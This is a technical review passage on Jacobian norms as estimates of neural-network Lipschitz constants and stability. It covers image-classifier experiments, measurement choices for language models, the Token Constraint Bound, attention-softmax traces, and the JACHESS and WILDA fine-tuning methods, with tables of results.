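If the explanation is right, moving training images towards the boundary should raise the largest norm only slightly. The researchers tested this on six convolutional networks, which are image models that apply the same small filter across the picture. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. A standard attack then altered each image by a distance of at most 0.5 to mislead the network:

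| Network width | Largest norm, original images | Largest norm, altered images | Change | Largest actual output change per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | −5.9% | 118.2 |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | +3.8% | 507.0 |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | −2.3% | 601.2 |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | +0.5% | 140.5 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | +4.5% | 102.7 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | −4.0% | 86.8 |

The largest norm rose in three networks, by at most 4.5%, and fell in the other three. The last column gives the strongest support for pointwise norms. The attack moved the output by up to 79–83% of what the largest norm on the original images would predict, so the steepest measured slopes correspond to actual output changes over a finite distance. But the attack is designed to cause errors rather than to find steep slopes, and the table covers only one training run per network. Searching directly for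 inputs with a high Jacobian norm would be a harder test.

Adding random noise to the inputs of small networks, to take those inputs outside the training distribution, again changed the lower bound little.

A result from Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, seems to conflict with this. They followed closed curves through the input space of a network trained on handwritten digits and found that the network was much less sensitive near training images than away from them. If slopes are steeper far from the data, a sample of training images will miss the steepest ones.

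Both findings can be true, because most training images may lie in flat areas while a few lie beside a steep boundary. The findings may also differ because Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, which is close to zero wherever the network is confident, while Khromov and Singh used the logits. This can't explain the whole difference, since Novak and colleagues saw the same pattern when they counted how often hidden units switched on or off along the curve, which softmax doesn't affect. Sampling near the data is therefore more reliable for estimating the largest slope on realistic inputs than for estimating the global constant.

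### The average norm

All of this evidence concerns the maximum Jacobian norm over many inputs, but studies often report the average. Khromov and Singh warn that the average can be much lower than the maximum and is not enough on its own to support claims about the Lipschitz constant.

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 inputs have a Jacobian norm of 1 and the last has a norm of 100. The maximum is 100, while the average is 1.1. Halving the norm at the 999 ordinary inputs would nearly halve the average and leave the maximum unchanged. Khromov and Singh found a similar pattern in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, where a long tail of images had unusually high norms.

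While a single network trains, the average Jacobian norm can grow at almost the same rate as the maximum. For ResNet50 in the last third of training, the maximum grew as the 0.49th power of the number of epochs and the average as the 0.48th power. The two diverged more across small networks with two to five hidden layers, where the maximum grew as the 2.03 power of depth and the average as the 1.19 power, so doubling the depth multiplies the maximum by 4.1 but the average by only 2.3. The average is therefore a better guide to how the maximum changes as one model trains than to how it differs between models of different designs.

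A related measure is geometric complexity, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define as the mean of the squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian over a dataset. Khromov and Singh call their average norm equivalent to it, but the two differ, since theirs averages spectral norms without squaring them. For a network with *d* inputs and *k* outputs, Dherin and colleagues prove that

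geometric complexity ≤ min(k, d) · L².

A small *L* therefore forces the geometric complexity to be small. Consistent with this, Dherin and colleagues found that a ResNet18 had lower geometric complexity when they penalised the spectral norms of its weight matrices more strongly. However, they note that a model with low geometric complexity can still have a high Lipschitz constant if it is steep where there are no training data.

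*On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) reports an "empirical Lipschitz constant" that is an average over inputs (the square root of the mean squared spectral norm) rather than a maximum. In the example with 1,000 inputs, it would be 3.3, which is a valid lower bound on *L* but 30 times smaller than the maximum over the same inputs.

### Spectral norms and networks with one output

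Khromov and Singh computed spectral norms throughout, so they tested replacing the supremum with values at sampled inputs, but not the further step of replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm. For a classifier with 1,000 outputs, that further step could raise the value by a factor of up to √1,000, or about 32.

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) is the other source that researchers cite for the proxy. Khromov and Singh say that the closeness of the lower bound is also visible in this paper, though not properly discussed there. The paper itself is about upper bounds. It starts from the fact that *L* equals the supremum of the gradient's norm over a convex domain. It then lets the slope of every hidden unit take any value between 0 and 1, even if no input produces that combination of slopes. This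 cannot lower the maximum, which the paper then bounds from above with a sequence of linear programs.

The method suits only small networks. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 units, the basic version needs about 1.5 million variables at the first useful level of accuracy and 930 million at the next. Latorre and colleagues shrink the optimization problem by using missing connections between units, but *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) reports that their method still ran out of memory on a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units.

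Latorre and colleagues state that lower bounds can give a general sense of a network's robustness but can't certify it. Their networks have a single output, so the Jacobian has one row and its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. The paper therefore provides no evidence that the Frobenius norm is a good substitute for the spectral norm when a model has thousands of outputs.

### Norms as predictors of generalisation

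Much of the earlier interest in Jacobian norms was in whether they predict how well a network performs on new data. Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected image classifiers and found that those with a lower average Frobenius norm on test images tended to generalise better. Training on random labels raised the norm, and augmenting the data with shifted images lowered it. Novak and colleagues caution against extending the result to tasks where there is less reason to prefer robust functions.

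The relation was weaker in convolutional networks. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, compared four designs trained on CIFAR-10. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian had a correlation with test loss of 0.12 for probabilities and 0.41 for logits. Their own measure, the variance of the change in the logits after adding random noise to the image, had a correlation of 0.65 and took less than a tenth of the time to compute.

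A norm that helps rank networks may not identify the inputs a network gets wrong. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found that misclassified images had high norms more often than correctly classified ones, but the correlation between an image's norm and its loss was only 0.03.

### Language models

Khromov and Singh left language to future research, and nobody appears to have published the same tests on a large language model. The closest work is by Gamba and colleagues. In their image models, the root-mean-square norm rose and fell with the test error as the models grew larger, and they report similar observations for machine translation. These results link the norm to test error but don't show how close the norm is to *L*.

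Recent papers on language models tend to assume a Lipschitz constant or bound it through the weights. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) analyses how random noise in the embeddings reaches the last block of a model, and assumes that the layers in between are locally Lipschitz. This assumption is mild, because every continuously differentiable function has a finite constant on a ball, but it leaves the constant's size unknown.

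*Scaling Makes It Possible* infers stability from the spectral norms of a model's weight matrices. It argues that residual connections don't raise the model's Lipschitz constant above the product of the layers' constants. This is wrong, because a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which can increase the layer's constant by as much as 1. Even a correct upper bound can fail to reflect changes that affect performance. When Khromov and Singh penalised the largest Jacobian norm while training a small network, the test loss improved but the upper bound hardly changed.

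## How the choice of input, output and scale changes the reading

Even an exact Jacobian norm is ambiguous unless we specify which inputs vary, which output is measured, at which token position, and in what units. Changing any of these can alter the norm by a factor of ten or more and reverse the ranking of two models or two prompts.

The input is usually the embeddings of every token in the prompt, but many prompts begin with fixed instructions. If these instructions take up 900 of 1,000 tokens and every token contributes equally, they account for 90% of the squared norm. Leaving their columns out of the Jacobian gives the sensitivity to the text that can change. The input can also be a hidden state inside the model, but the norm then doesn't measure the effect of earlier layers.

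Choosing an output means choosing its position as well as its type. An answer of 20 tokens has 20 Jacobians, one for each prediction. The norm may be high where the model chooses between "yes" and "no" and low where it finishes a word. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the Jacobian of the first answer token with respect to the question holds that reasoning fixed. Its norm may be low because the model reliably copies its written conclusion, even if a small change to the question would have led to a different conclusion.

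### Rescaling a model without changing its predictions

The logits are *Wh*, the output matrix times the last position's normalised hidden state. Multiply *h* by 10, for example by making the learned factors in the final normalisation ten times larger, and divide *W* by 10. Every logit, probability and answer stays the same, but some Jacobian norms change:

| Output and input of the Jacobian | Effect on its norm |
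|---|---|
| Hidden state *h*, with respect to the embeddings | 10 times larger |
| Logits, with respect to the embeddings | none |
| Probabilities, with respect to *h* | 10 times smaller |

Measuring how *h* responds to the embeddings would suggest that the model had become ten times less stable, while measuring how the probabilities respond to *h* would suggest the opposite. Separately trained models can differ in the size of their hidden states for reasons unrelated to stability, so comparing the raw Jacobian norms of their hidden states can mislead in the same way. Dividing each norm by the length of that model's *h* removes this effect.

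The scale of the embeddings also affects the Jacobian norm. Google's Gemma-2-2B multiplies every vector from its embedding table by 48, the square root of its 2,304 dimensions, before the first layer. For the same model and prompt, differentiating with respect to the table vectors therefore gives a norm 48 times larger than differentiating with respect to the multiplied vectors.

### Prompt length and a fair comparison

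The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian for a whole prompt is the sum of the squared norms for its individual tokens. If each of *n* tokens has a norm of *b*, the total norm is *b*√n, so going from 100 tokens to 400 doubles it. But the norm for each token may shrink as the prompt gets longer. If the output were a plain average of the token vectors, each token's norm would be proportional to 1/n and the total to 1/√n, so going from 100 tokens to 400 would halve the total. Length alone can therefore make the norm for a long prompt larger or smaller than the norm for a short one.

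Whether to divide the Jacobian norm ‖J‖_F by √n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, depends on the kind of input change being studied. If a rewording replaces one word, the sensitivity to a single token matters, and its root-mean-square value over the prompt is ‖J‖_F/√n. If every embedding receives random noise of the same size, longer prompts receive more noise in total, so the undivided norm correctly predicts the typical change in the output.

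To compare models, one can express both the input noise and the output change in relative terms. Noise with standard deviation *s* in every coordinate moves the output by about s·‖J‖_F, as an earlier section showed. Here *s* is 1% of the typical size of an embedding's entries, and the resulting change is divided by the length of *h*. Suppose model A has a Jacobian norm of 500 and embedding entries of about 0.01, while model B has a norm of 20 and entries of about 0.5. The noise moves A's hidden state by about 0.0001 × 500 = 0.05 and B's by about 0.005 × 20 = 0.1. If their hidden states are equally long, B is twice as sensitive in relative terms, although A's raw norm is 25 times larger.

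For prompt sensitivity, it would be better to set *s* to the typical distance between the embeddings of interchangeable words than to a fixed percentage. If the output is the logits, the natural divisor is the margin, because the radius within which the top token can't change depends on the ratio of the margin to the slope. Comparing adapted versions of one base model avoids some of these problems, if the adaptation doesn't change the embeddings or the size of the hidden states.

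### Logits, log probabilities and probabilities

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, but the logits' Jacobian includes such shifts. If a change in one input number raises all 128,256 logits of Llama 3 8B at a rate of 0.01, that shift alone contributes a norm of 0.01 × √128,256 ≈ 3.6. Subtracting the average logit from every logit before differentiating removes this contribution.

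When the output is log probabilities, the Jacobian norm gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. A token whose probability doubles from one in a trillion to two in a trillion counts as much as one whose probability doubles from 30% to 60%. Rare tokens hardly matter when the output is probabilities, but the norm is then close to zero wherever the model is confident.

Doubling every logit doubles the Jacobian norm of the logits but does not change the radius within which the top token cannot change. The effect on the norm of the probabilities depends on the probabilities themselves. That norm also doubles if the model is split evenly between two tokens, but if the probabilities are 99% and 1%, they become 99.99% and 0.01%, and the norm falls by a factor of about 48.

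Varga and colleagues preferred logits for their training penalty because softmax can shrink the gradients the network learns from. In their experiments on small image classifiers, logits also worked better than the probabilities that Sokolić and colleagues had used. However, Varga and colleagues wanted a penalty that improves accuracy, not a measure of stability.

They also tested the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this gradient is *J*ᵀ(p − y), where *J* is the logits' Jacobian, *p* the vector of probabilities, and *y* a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is close to zero when the model is confident and right, but can be large when it is confident and wrong. Unlike the logits' Jacobian, the loss gradient therefore depends on the correct answer.

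### The Token Constraint Bound

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; accepted at ICLR as *How Stable is the Next Token?*) measures how the next-token probabilities respond to changes in the last hidden state. The Jacobian of the logits with respect to this state is *W* for every prompt, so it can't be used to compare prompts. The Jacobian of the probabilities does vary with the prompt, and its norm has a closed form.

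Let oᵢ be the probability of token *i* and wᵢ its output embedding, which is row *i* of *W*. Let μ = Σ oⱼwⱼ be the average of the output embeddings, weighted by probability. Differentiating softmax gives oᵢ(wᵢ − μ) as row *i* of the Jacobian, and adding up the squared lengths of the rows gives

‖J‖_F² = Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖².

One can calculate this from an ordinary forward pass. The norm is large when likely tokens have output embeddings far from the average. Liu and colleagues then choose a tolerance ε for the change in the vector of probabilities and define the Token Constraint Bound as the radius

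δ = ε / ‖J‖_F.

To first order, the probabilities change by at most ε if *h* moves by less than δ. A larger radius δ is supposed to mean a more stable prediction.

Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 in all their experiments because they were interested in relative values. This tolerance is too loose to guarantee that the most likely token stays the same. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities o₁ and o₂, a change of length (o₁ − o₂)/√2 can make them equal, and this length is never more than 0.71.

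They tested the measure on Llama 3.1 8B, using two sets of prompts. They compared the radius with the margin and with the effective vocabulary, 1/Σoᵢ², which equals *n* when the model spreads its probability evenly over *n* tokens:

| Prompts | Correlation of radius with effective vocabulary | Correlation of radius with margin |
|---|---|---|
| 309 diverse prompts | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions | 0.08 | 0.62 |

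On confident prompts, a wider margin went with a larger radius, as expected of a stability measure. On diverse prompts, the radius was larger when the model was less certain which token to choose, and it tended to be larger when the margin was narrower. The paper's appendix explains why the correlation with the margin should be near zero on diverse prompts, but the measured correlation was −0.40.

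### Why a model with no preference looks stable

A simplified model shows where these correlations come from. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens whose output embeddings all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Real output embeddings aren't perpendicular, but Liu and colleagues' approximation, which treats the entries of *W* as random, gives the same formula up to a constant factor.

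If the model is evenly split between two tokens, μ lies halfway between their embeddings, at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. The squared norm is 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.25, so the norm is 0.5. If the split is 99% to 1%, the squared distances are 0.0002 for the likelier token and 1.96 for the other, and the norm is √(0.99² × 0.0002 + 0.01² × 1.96) = 0.02. If the probability is spread evenly over all 10,000 tokens, each token adds about 0.0001² to the squared norm, and the norm is √(10,000 × 0.0001²) = 0.01.

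Because the logits are linear in *h*, one can also calculate exactly how far *h* must move before another token's logit equals the top token's. For another token *j*, this distance is the gap between the two logits divided by ‖w₁ − wⱼ‖, and the smallest such distance is the true radius.

| Next-token probabilities | Norm for log probabilities | Norm for probabilities | δ with ε = 1 | Exact distance to a tie for the top token |
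|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 141 | 0.02 | 51 | 3.25 |
| 50% and 50% | 122 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Even over 100 tokens | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Even over 10,000 tokens | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |

The radius δ is smallest when the model splits its probability about evenly between two tokens, and it grows as the prediction becomes either more certain or more evenly spread. It can therefore increase with the margin on confident prompts and with the effective vocabulary on diverse ones. By this measure, the most stable model in the table is the one that gives every token the same probability, even though the slightest change in *h* would change its top token. The norm computed from log probabilities is also lowest for that model, and it makes the 99% prediction look the least stable.

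Liu and colleagues call such cases "uncertain but stable". In their example, a model asked to name a common pet gives "dog" a probability of 50%, "ant" 30%, and "tiger" and "whale" 10% each. They argue that if the output embeddings of "dog" and "ant" are close together, the model is uncertain between those two but in no danger of switching to "tiger". The exact distance supports part of this argument, because *h* must move farther to close a given gap between two logits when their embeddings are close together. Even a low-confidence choice can therefore be robust.

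This reasoning concerns embeddings that are close together, but the radius also grows when probability is spread over embeddings that are far apart, as in the table. A large radius in that case is weak evidence of stability, even if an even distribution stays roughly even after a small push, because Euclidean distance between probability vectors is a poor measure of change when no token has much probability. For example, if one distribution is spread evenly over 5,000 tokens and another over 5,000 different tokens, samples from the two would never match, yet the distance between them is only 0.02, far below the tolerance of 1.

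Liu and colleagues compared 16 text prefixes and found that the radius rose almost linearly with the difference in meaning between each prefix and a target prefix, although they had expected effective context to increase the radius. If the mismatched prefixes made it harder to predict what came next, flatter predictions would also explain these larger radii.

### Very large radii

When the model strongly favours one token, δ overestimates the true radius. In the table, δ is 51 when the two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, but a movement of 3.25 is enough to tie them. Part of the error comes from setting ε to 1, but reducing it to 0.69, the smallest change in the probabilities that produces a tie, only lowers δ to 35. The rest comes from using the slope at a single point, since the slope grows from 0.02 to 0.5 as *h* moves towards the tie.

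When the model is confident, each extra unit of margin multiplies δ by about 2.7, so the radius can become very large. Liu and colleagues varied the prompt for one school mathematics problem about a man who trims tree branches. The original prompt gave the right answer, with a radius of 8.2. They then added an irrelevant remark that the man works seven days a week, along with various examples and instructions. All seven altered prompts gave wrong answers and had larger radii, from 10.4 to 49,450.

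A radius of 49,450 cannot be the distance a hidden state must move before the prediction changes. The final normalisation limits the length of Llama's hidden states to 64 times the largest learned factor. Even if that factor were 10, no two hidden states could be more than 1,280 apart. A ball of radius 49,450 around any hidden state would therefore contain the hidden states of every possible prompt, including those for which the model predicts a different token.

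Liu and colleagues describe the prediction as confidently and stably wrong, but they measured the radius just before the final number, after the model had written out its reasoning. The radius may therefore reflect only the model's confidence in copying a result it had already reached. It doesn't show whether rewording the question would have changed the reasoning.

The best evidence that the bound is useful comes from a comparison of ways to improve prompts. Prompts chosen by how much probability the model gave the right answer reached 70% accuracy, which fell to 40% in the worst case when the researchers altered the prompts slightly. Prompts improved for both accuracy and a larger radius reached 72%, and 65% in the worst case. The worst case improved much more than ordinary accuracy, but the researchers refined the examples and instructions in these prompts as they went, so the gain may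 come from better prompts in general rather than from the larger radius.

The exact distance to a tie would avoid the problems with both very confident and evenly split predictions, and it takes little extra computation. But it covers only the step from the last hidden state to the next token. If a rewording moves one model's hidden state by 10 and another's by 1, the first model may change its answer before the second does, even if its distance to a tie is larger.

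### The trace of attention's softmax Jacobian

The softmax that produces attention weights has its own Jacobian, which appeared earlier in the bound by Yudin and colleagues. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use it to predict whether a model's answer is correct. If a position gives weight pᵢ to token *i*, the trace of this Jacobian is

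1 − Σ pᵢ².

The HeadEntropy method averages the trace over tokens and attention heads. A low average means most heads focus on a few tokens, which the researchers take as a sign that the answer is correct.

The trace and the Frobenius norm can differ greatly when weights are spread evenly over many tokens. For weights split evenly between two tokens, the Jacobian has one nonzero eigenvalue of 0.5, so both measures are 0.5. For weights spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, the Jacobian has 9,999 eigenvalues of 0.0001. The Frobenius norm falls to 0.01, which can make the output look very stable, but the trace rises to 0.9999, which can make it look very unstable.

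Ostmeier and colleagues chose the trace because they reasoned that a high trace marks an attention pattern that further training would easily change, and that answers based on such patterns are less likely to have support in the training data. To test this, they used 1,000 trivia questions to compare five training stages of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. For the questions whose correct answers gained the most probability between stages, the trace ended up lower than for those in the middle of the range. The pooled difference was only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference appeared between every pair of successive stages. They acknowledge that the link to training only motivates the method, since the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches each head, which they did not measure.

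Across five models and five sets of questions, the method scored a randomly chosen correct answer better than a randomly chosen wrong one 73.6% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the other methods that needed no training reached 68.5%. Results varied widely between models, from 80–82% for three Qwen3 models to 53.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

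## Jacobian norms in language model training and comparison

Researchers reduce the Frobenius norm of a language model's Jacobian by adding it to the training loss, and they compare the norm between models to argue that one is more stable. Josip Jukić and Jan Šnajder of the University of Zagreb did the first in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* and the second in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*. Their methods improved the models' scores in both papers, but other things changed along with the norm, so it is uncertain how much the norm contributed.

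### A penalty on every layer

JACHESS is a way of fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. Earlier penalties of this kind acted on the Jacobian of the logits. JACHESS penalises the Jacobian of every layer's output with respect to the embeddings, and it adds second derivatives:

penalty = Σₖ λₖ · ( ‖J⁽ᵏ⁾‖_F + Σ_d ‖H_d⁽ᵏ⁾‖_F )

J⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Jacobian of layer *k*, λₖ is that layer's weight in the penalty, and H_d⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Hessian of the *d*-th number in the layer's output. The Hessian's entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which that output's slope with respect to input *i* changes as input *j* changes.

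The Hessian matters because a Jacobian gives the slope at a single input, while a Lipschitz constant depends on the slopes at all nearby inputs. If the Jacobian changes by at most *B* per unit of distance within distance *r* of an input, the slope anywhere in that ball is at most the slope at the centre plus *B·r*. For example, the function (x₁², x₂) from the first section has a slope of 2 at (1, 0), and its second derivative is 2 everywhere. The slope within 0.5 of that point is at most 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, which equals the local Lipschitz constant.

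JACHESS gives no such guarantee, because it measures the Hessian only at the inputs it trains on. For tanh(100x), the second derivative at x = 0.1 is about −0.00016, even though the slope reaches 100 at x = 0.

A full Hessian penalty would also take far too much computation. A 100-token prompt to Llama 2 7B is an input of 409,600 numbers, so one Hessian has 1.7 × 10¹¹ entries. Each layer has 4,096 Hessians for a single token position, one for each output number. JACHESS estimates the Hessian norms with random vectors, as it does for the Jacobian, and by default samples only 10 output numbers per layer for each batch.

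A softmax computes the layer weights from the pretrained model's norms and gives the flattest layers the strongest penalty. Jukić and Šnajder wanted fine-tuning to preserve the pretrained model's pattern of flat and steep layers.

The penalty doesn't require a correct answer, so training can also apply it to unlabelled texts. One version of JACHESS adds the penalty to the training loss on labelled examples. The other alternates between the ordinary loss on labelled examples and the penalty alone on separate unlabelled texts. Minimising the penalty alone for long enough would push the model towards a constant output, which has a Jacobian of zero. The alternation works against this, as do the penalty's small weights, which add up to the learning rate (0.0001 for Llama 2 7B).

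In Jukić's 2025 thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, training with the penalty used 1,000 unlabelled texts by default, alongside at most 10,000 labelled ones, and took about 1.22 times as long as training without it. With as many unlabelled texts as labelled ones, it took 3.2 times as long.

### Scores on Llama 2 7B

Jukić and Šnajder tested JACHESS on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. They trained five times for each of eight tasks and averaged the scores. The average mixes accuracies with F1 scores and correlations, so a score of 0.868 doesn't mean that 86.8% of the answers were right. The table also includes a rival method added in the thesis.

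| Method for Llama 2 7B | Texts for the penalty | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 0.868 |
| Jacobian of the logits | labelled | 0.852 |
| Jacobian of the logits | unlabelled | 0.863 |
| Jacobian and Hessian of the logits | labelled | 0.862 |
| Jacobian and Hessian of the logits | unlabelled | 0.866 |
| Extra next-token training on task texts | no penalty | 0.875 |
| JACHESS without Hessian terms | unlabelled | 0.873 |
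| JACHESS | labelled | 0.876 |
| JACHESS | unlabelled | 0.895 |

JACHESS with unlabelled texts had the highest average score, 0.027 above ordinary fine-tuning. But all the penalties on the logits lowered the average. Penalising the Jacobian of the logits on the labelled texts lowered it most, by 0.016, although this is the most direct way to make the model's output less sensitive to its input.

### How much of the gain the Jacobian norm explains

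The clearest evidence comes from runs in which Jukić and Šnajder left out the Hessian terms and kept the Jacobian terms on every layer:

| Model | No penalty | Jacobian terms only | Jacobian and Hessian terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.783 |
| OPT 125M | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.739 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.846 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.868 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.868 | 0.873 | 0.895 |

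Across the five models, the Jacobian terms alone raised the average by a mean of 0.004, though they lowered it in one model. Adding the Hessian terms raised it by a further 0.025. In Llama 2 7B, the Jacobian terms alone raised the average by 0.005, about a fifth of the full gain.

This doesn't prove that the Jacobian terms contribute only a fifth, because the two kinds of terms may work better together than apart. Training with the Hessian terms alone would help settle this. The Jacobian norm would be unnecessary if that also gave 0.895, whereas a result of 0.875 would mean that most of the gain comes from combining the two.

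More curvature control can also make results worse. With 50 Hessians per layer instead of 10, the average for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.895 to 0.880, and BERT lost nearly all its gain. Jukić and Šnajder attribute these declines to excessive smoothing.

The choice of layer weights mattered more than the Hessian terms. Equal weights on all layers gave Llama 2 7B an average of 0.883. When Jukić and Šnajder reversed the scheme so that the steepest layers received the strongest penalty, the average dropped to 0.819, well below ordinary fine-tuning. The reversed scheme did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in all five models, though only by 0.002 in the smallest OPT model.

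The drop under the reversed scheme, which penalized the layers with the highest Jacobian norms most, suggests that high norms are not simply harmful and that some are necessary for the task. This fits the earlier argument that a useful model must respond sharply to some changes. The reversed scheme may also have applied too large a total penalty, since the same weight has a larger effect on a layer with a larger norm.

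Unlabelled texts also account for part of the gain. JACHESS reached 0.876 with its penalty applied to the labelled texts and 0.895 with it applied to the unlabelled ones, so 0.019 of the total gain of 0.027 appeared only with unlabelled texts. Seeing more text of the right kind may explain some of that difference but probably not all of it, since extra next-token training on unlabelled task texts reached only 0.875. A more specific explanation is that fine-tuning already controls the model's outputs at labelled examples, while a penalty at other inputs controls the model where the ordinary loss does not constrain it.

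### Noise, missing words and calibration

GLUE scores measure whether answers are right, not how stable they are. The JACHESS paper tested stability more directly by replacing some of the input tokens after fine-tuning. The thesis specifies that the replacement was a placeholder for unknown tokens. With 20% of the tokens replaced, Llama 2 7B scored 0.786 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.829 after JACHESS.

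Most of this difference of 0.043 was already there on intact texts, where JACHESS led by 0.027. To isolate stability, one can subtract each model's score on corrupted texts from its score on intact ones:

| Model | Loss after ordinary fine-tuning | Loss with a penalty on the logits' Jacobian | Loss with JACHESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.054 |
| OPT 125M | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.035 |
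| OPT 1.3B | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.044 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.066 |

Both penalised versions in the table use unlabelled texts. The penalty on the logits' Jacobian reduced the loss in all five models, and reduced it more than JACHESS did in the two largest. JACHESS made no difference to the loss in OPT 6.7B. In Llama 2 7B, penalising the logits' Jacobian made the model slightly worse on intact texts but less sensitive to damage. Penalising the Jacobian norm therefore seems more useful for improving stability than for raising scores.

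This is still indirect evidence about small changes, because replacing a fifth of the tokens moves the embeddings a long way. The replacement also removes information, so even a perfect model would sometimes have to change its answer, for example when the missing word is "not".

Adding random noise to the embeddings comes closer to testing what the Frobenius norm measures, which is the average response to small noise. Jukić and Šnajder found that models trained with JACHESS kept their scores better as the noise grew. But the method that penalises the Jacobian and Hessian of the logits did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning, even though it directly penalises what should determine how the logits respond to noise. They suggest that JACHESS did better because it acts on all layers. Other possible explanations are that the logit penalty was too weak, that the noise was too large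 for slopes at one point to matter, or that the margins shrank along with the slopes.

The thesis also tested models on data from a different source, for example by fine-tuning on one set of paraphrases and testing on another. For Llama 2 7B, the penalty on the logits' Jacobian raised the score in all six tests, by 0.008 to 0.020. JACHESS raised it more in every test, by up to 0.071. This is another hint that lower norms help most when the input departs from the training data, although text from a new source differs from the old text by more than a small perturbation.

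JACHESS also lowered the Brier score of Llama 2 7B from 0.167 to 0.089 across six yes-or-no tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The thesis therefore also reports the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error fell from 0.034 to 0.017.

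A model's calibration can improve without its answers becoming more stable. A penalty on the Jacobian norm can make an overconfident model less confident just by scaling down its logits, which doesn't change how far an input must move before the top token changes. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep its answer when someone changes the prompt.

### A student that corrects its teacher

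WILDA, the method in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*, addresses a weakness of in-context learning without using a Jacobian penalty. In-context learning puts solved examples of a task in the prompt before the actual question, and the model's score often depends on which examples are used and in what order.

WILDA moves the examples out of the prompt and into the model's weights:

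1. A language model acts as the teacher. It receives 16 solved examples, followed by a question without a known answer.
2. The teacher's probabilities for the next token become the training target for that question.
3. The same model with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, acts as the student. It receives only the question and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.
4. Training runs through 100 such questions ten times. In the main version, the order of the teacher's examples changes each time.

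The adapter has 0.1 to 0.3% as many weights as the model. After training, the student answers new questions with no examples in its prompt.

The student often scored higher than the teacher whose answers it had copied. Jukić and Šnajder explain this using theoretical work by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, in which a student that gives similar answers to similar inputs can correct some of its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher answers four of five similar questions correctly and the fifth wrongly. To reproduce all five answers, the student would have to change its output sharply between the fifth question and the other four, as the lower bound in the first section requires. If its slopes are too low for such a change, training favours the answer that fits most of the group, and the student gets the fifth question right.

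But low slopes favour the majority answer whether it is right or wrong. If the fifth question contains a "not" that reverses its meaning, the same mechanism replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The argument therefore also assumes that the teacher is right about most questions in each neighbourhood and that neighbouring questions have the same answer.

### The norms of prompted and trained models

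Jukić and Šnajder computed the Frobenius norm of the student's Jacobian, from the embeddings to what they call the penultimate layer, to show that the student has low slopes. They used Llama 3 8B on questions pooled from the GLUE tasks. They compared the student with the model given solved examples in its prompt, and with pattern-based fine-tuning, which trains an adapter of the same type on task data formatted as prompts. They rescaled the norms to the range 0 to 1 and plotted a histogram for each method. The student's norms were clearly the lowest.

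The student's scores also varied least when the researchers repeated each experiment ten times with different solved examples. The table gives the average and standard deviation on four of the tasks:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Pattern-based fine-tuning | WILDA student |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 75.1 ± 6.5 | 73.2 ± 3.8 | 86.0 ± 0.6 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 77.0 ± 5.5 | 77.8 ± 6.0 | 81.4 ± 2.2 |
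| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 58.5 ± 4.0 | 56.5 ± 3.0 | 64.3 ± 2.2 |
| SST (is a review positive?) | 93.5 ± 2.0 | 93.8 ± 1.5 | 96.1 ± 1.2 |

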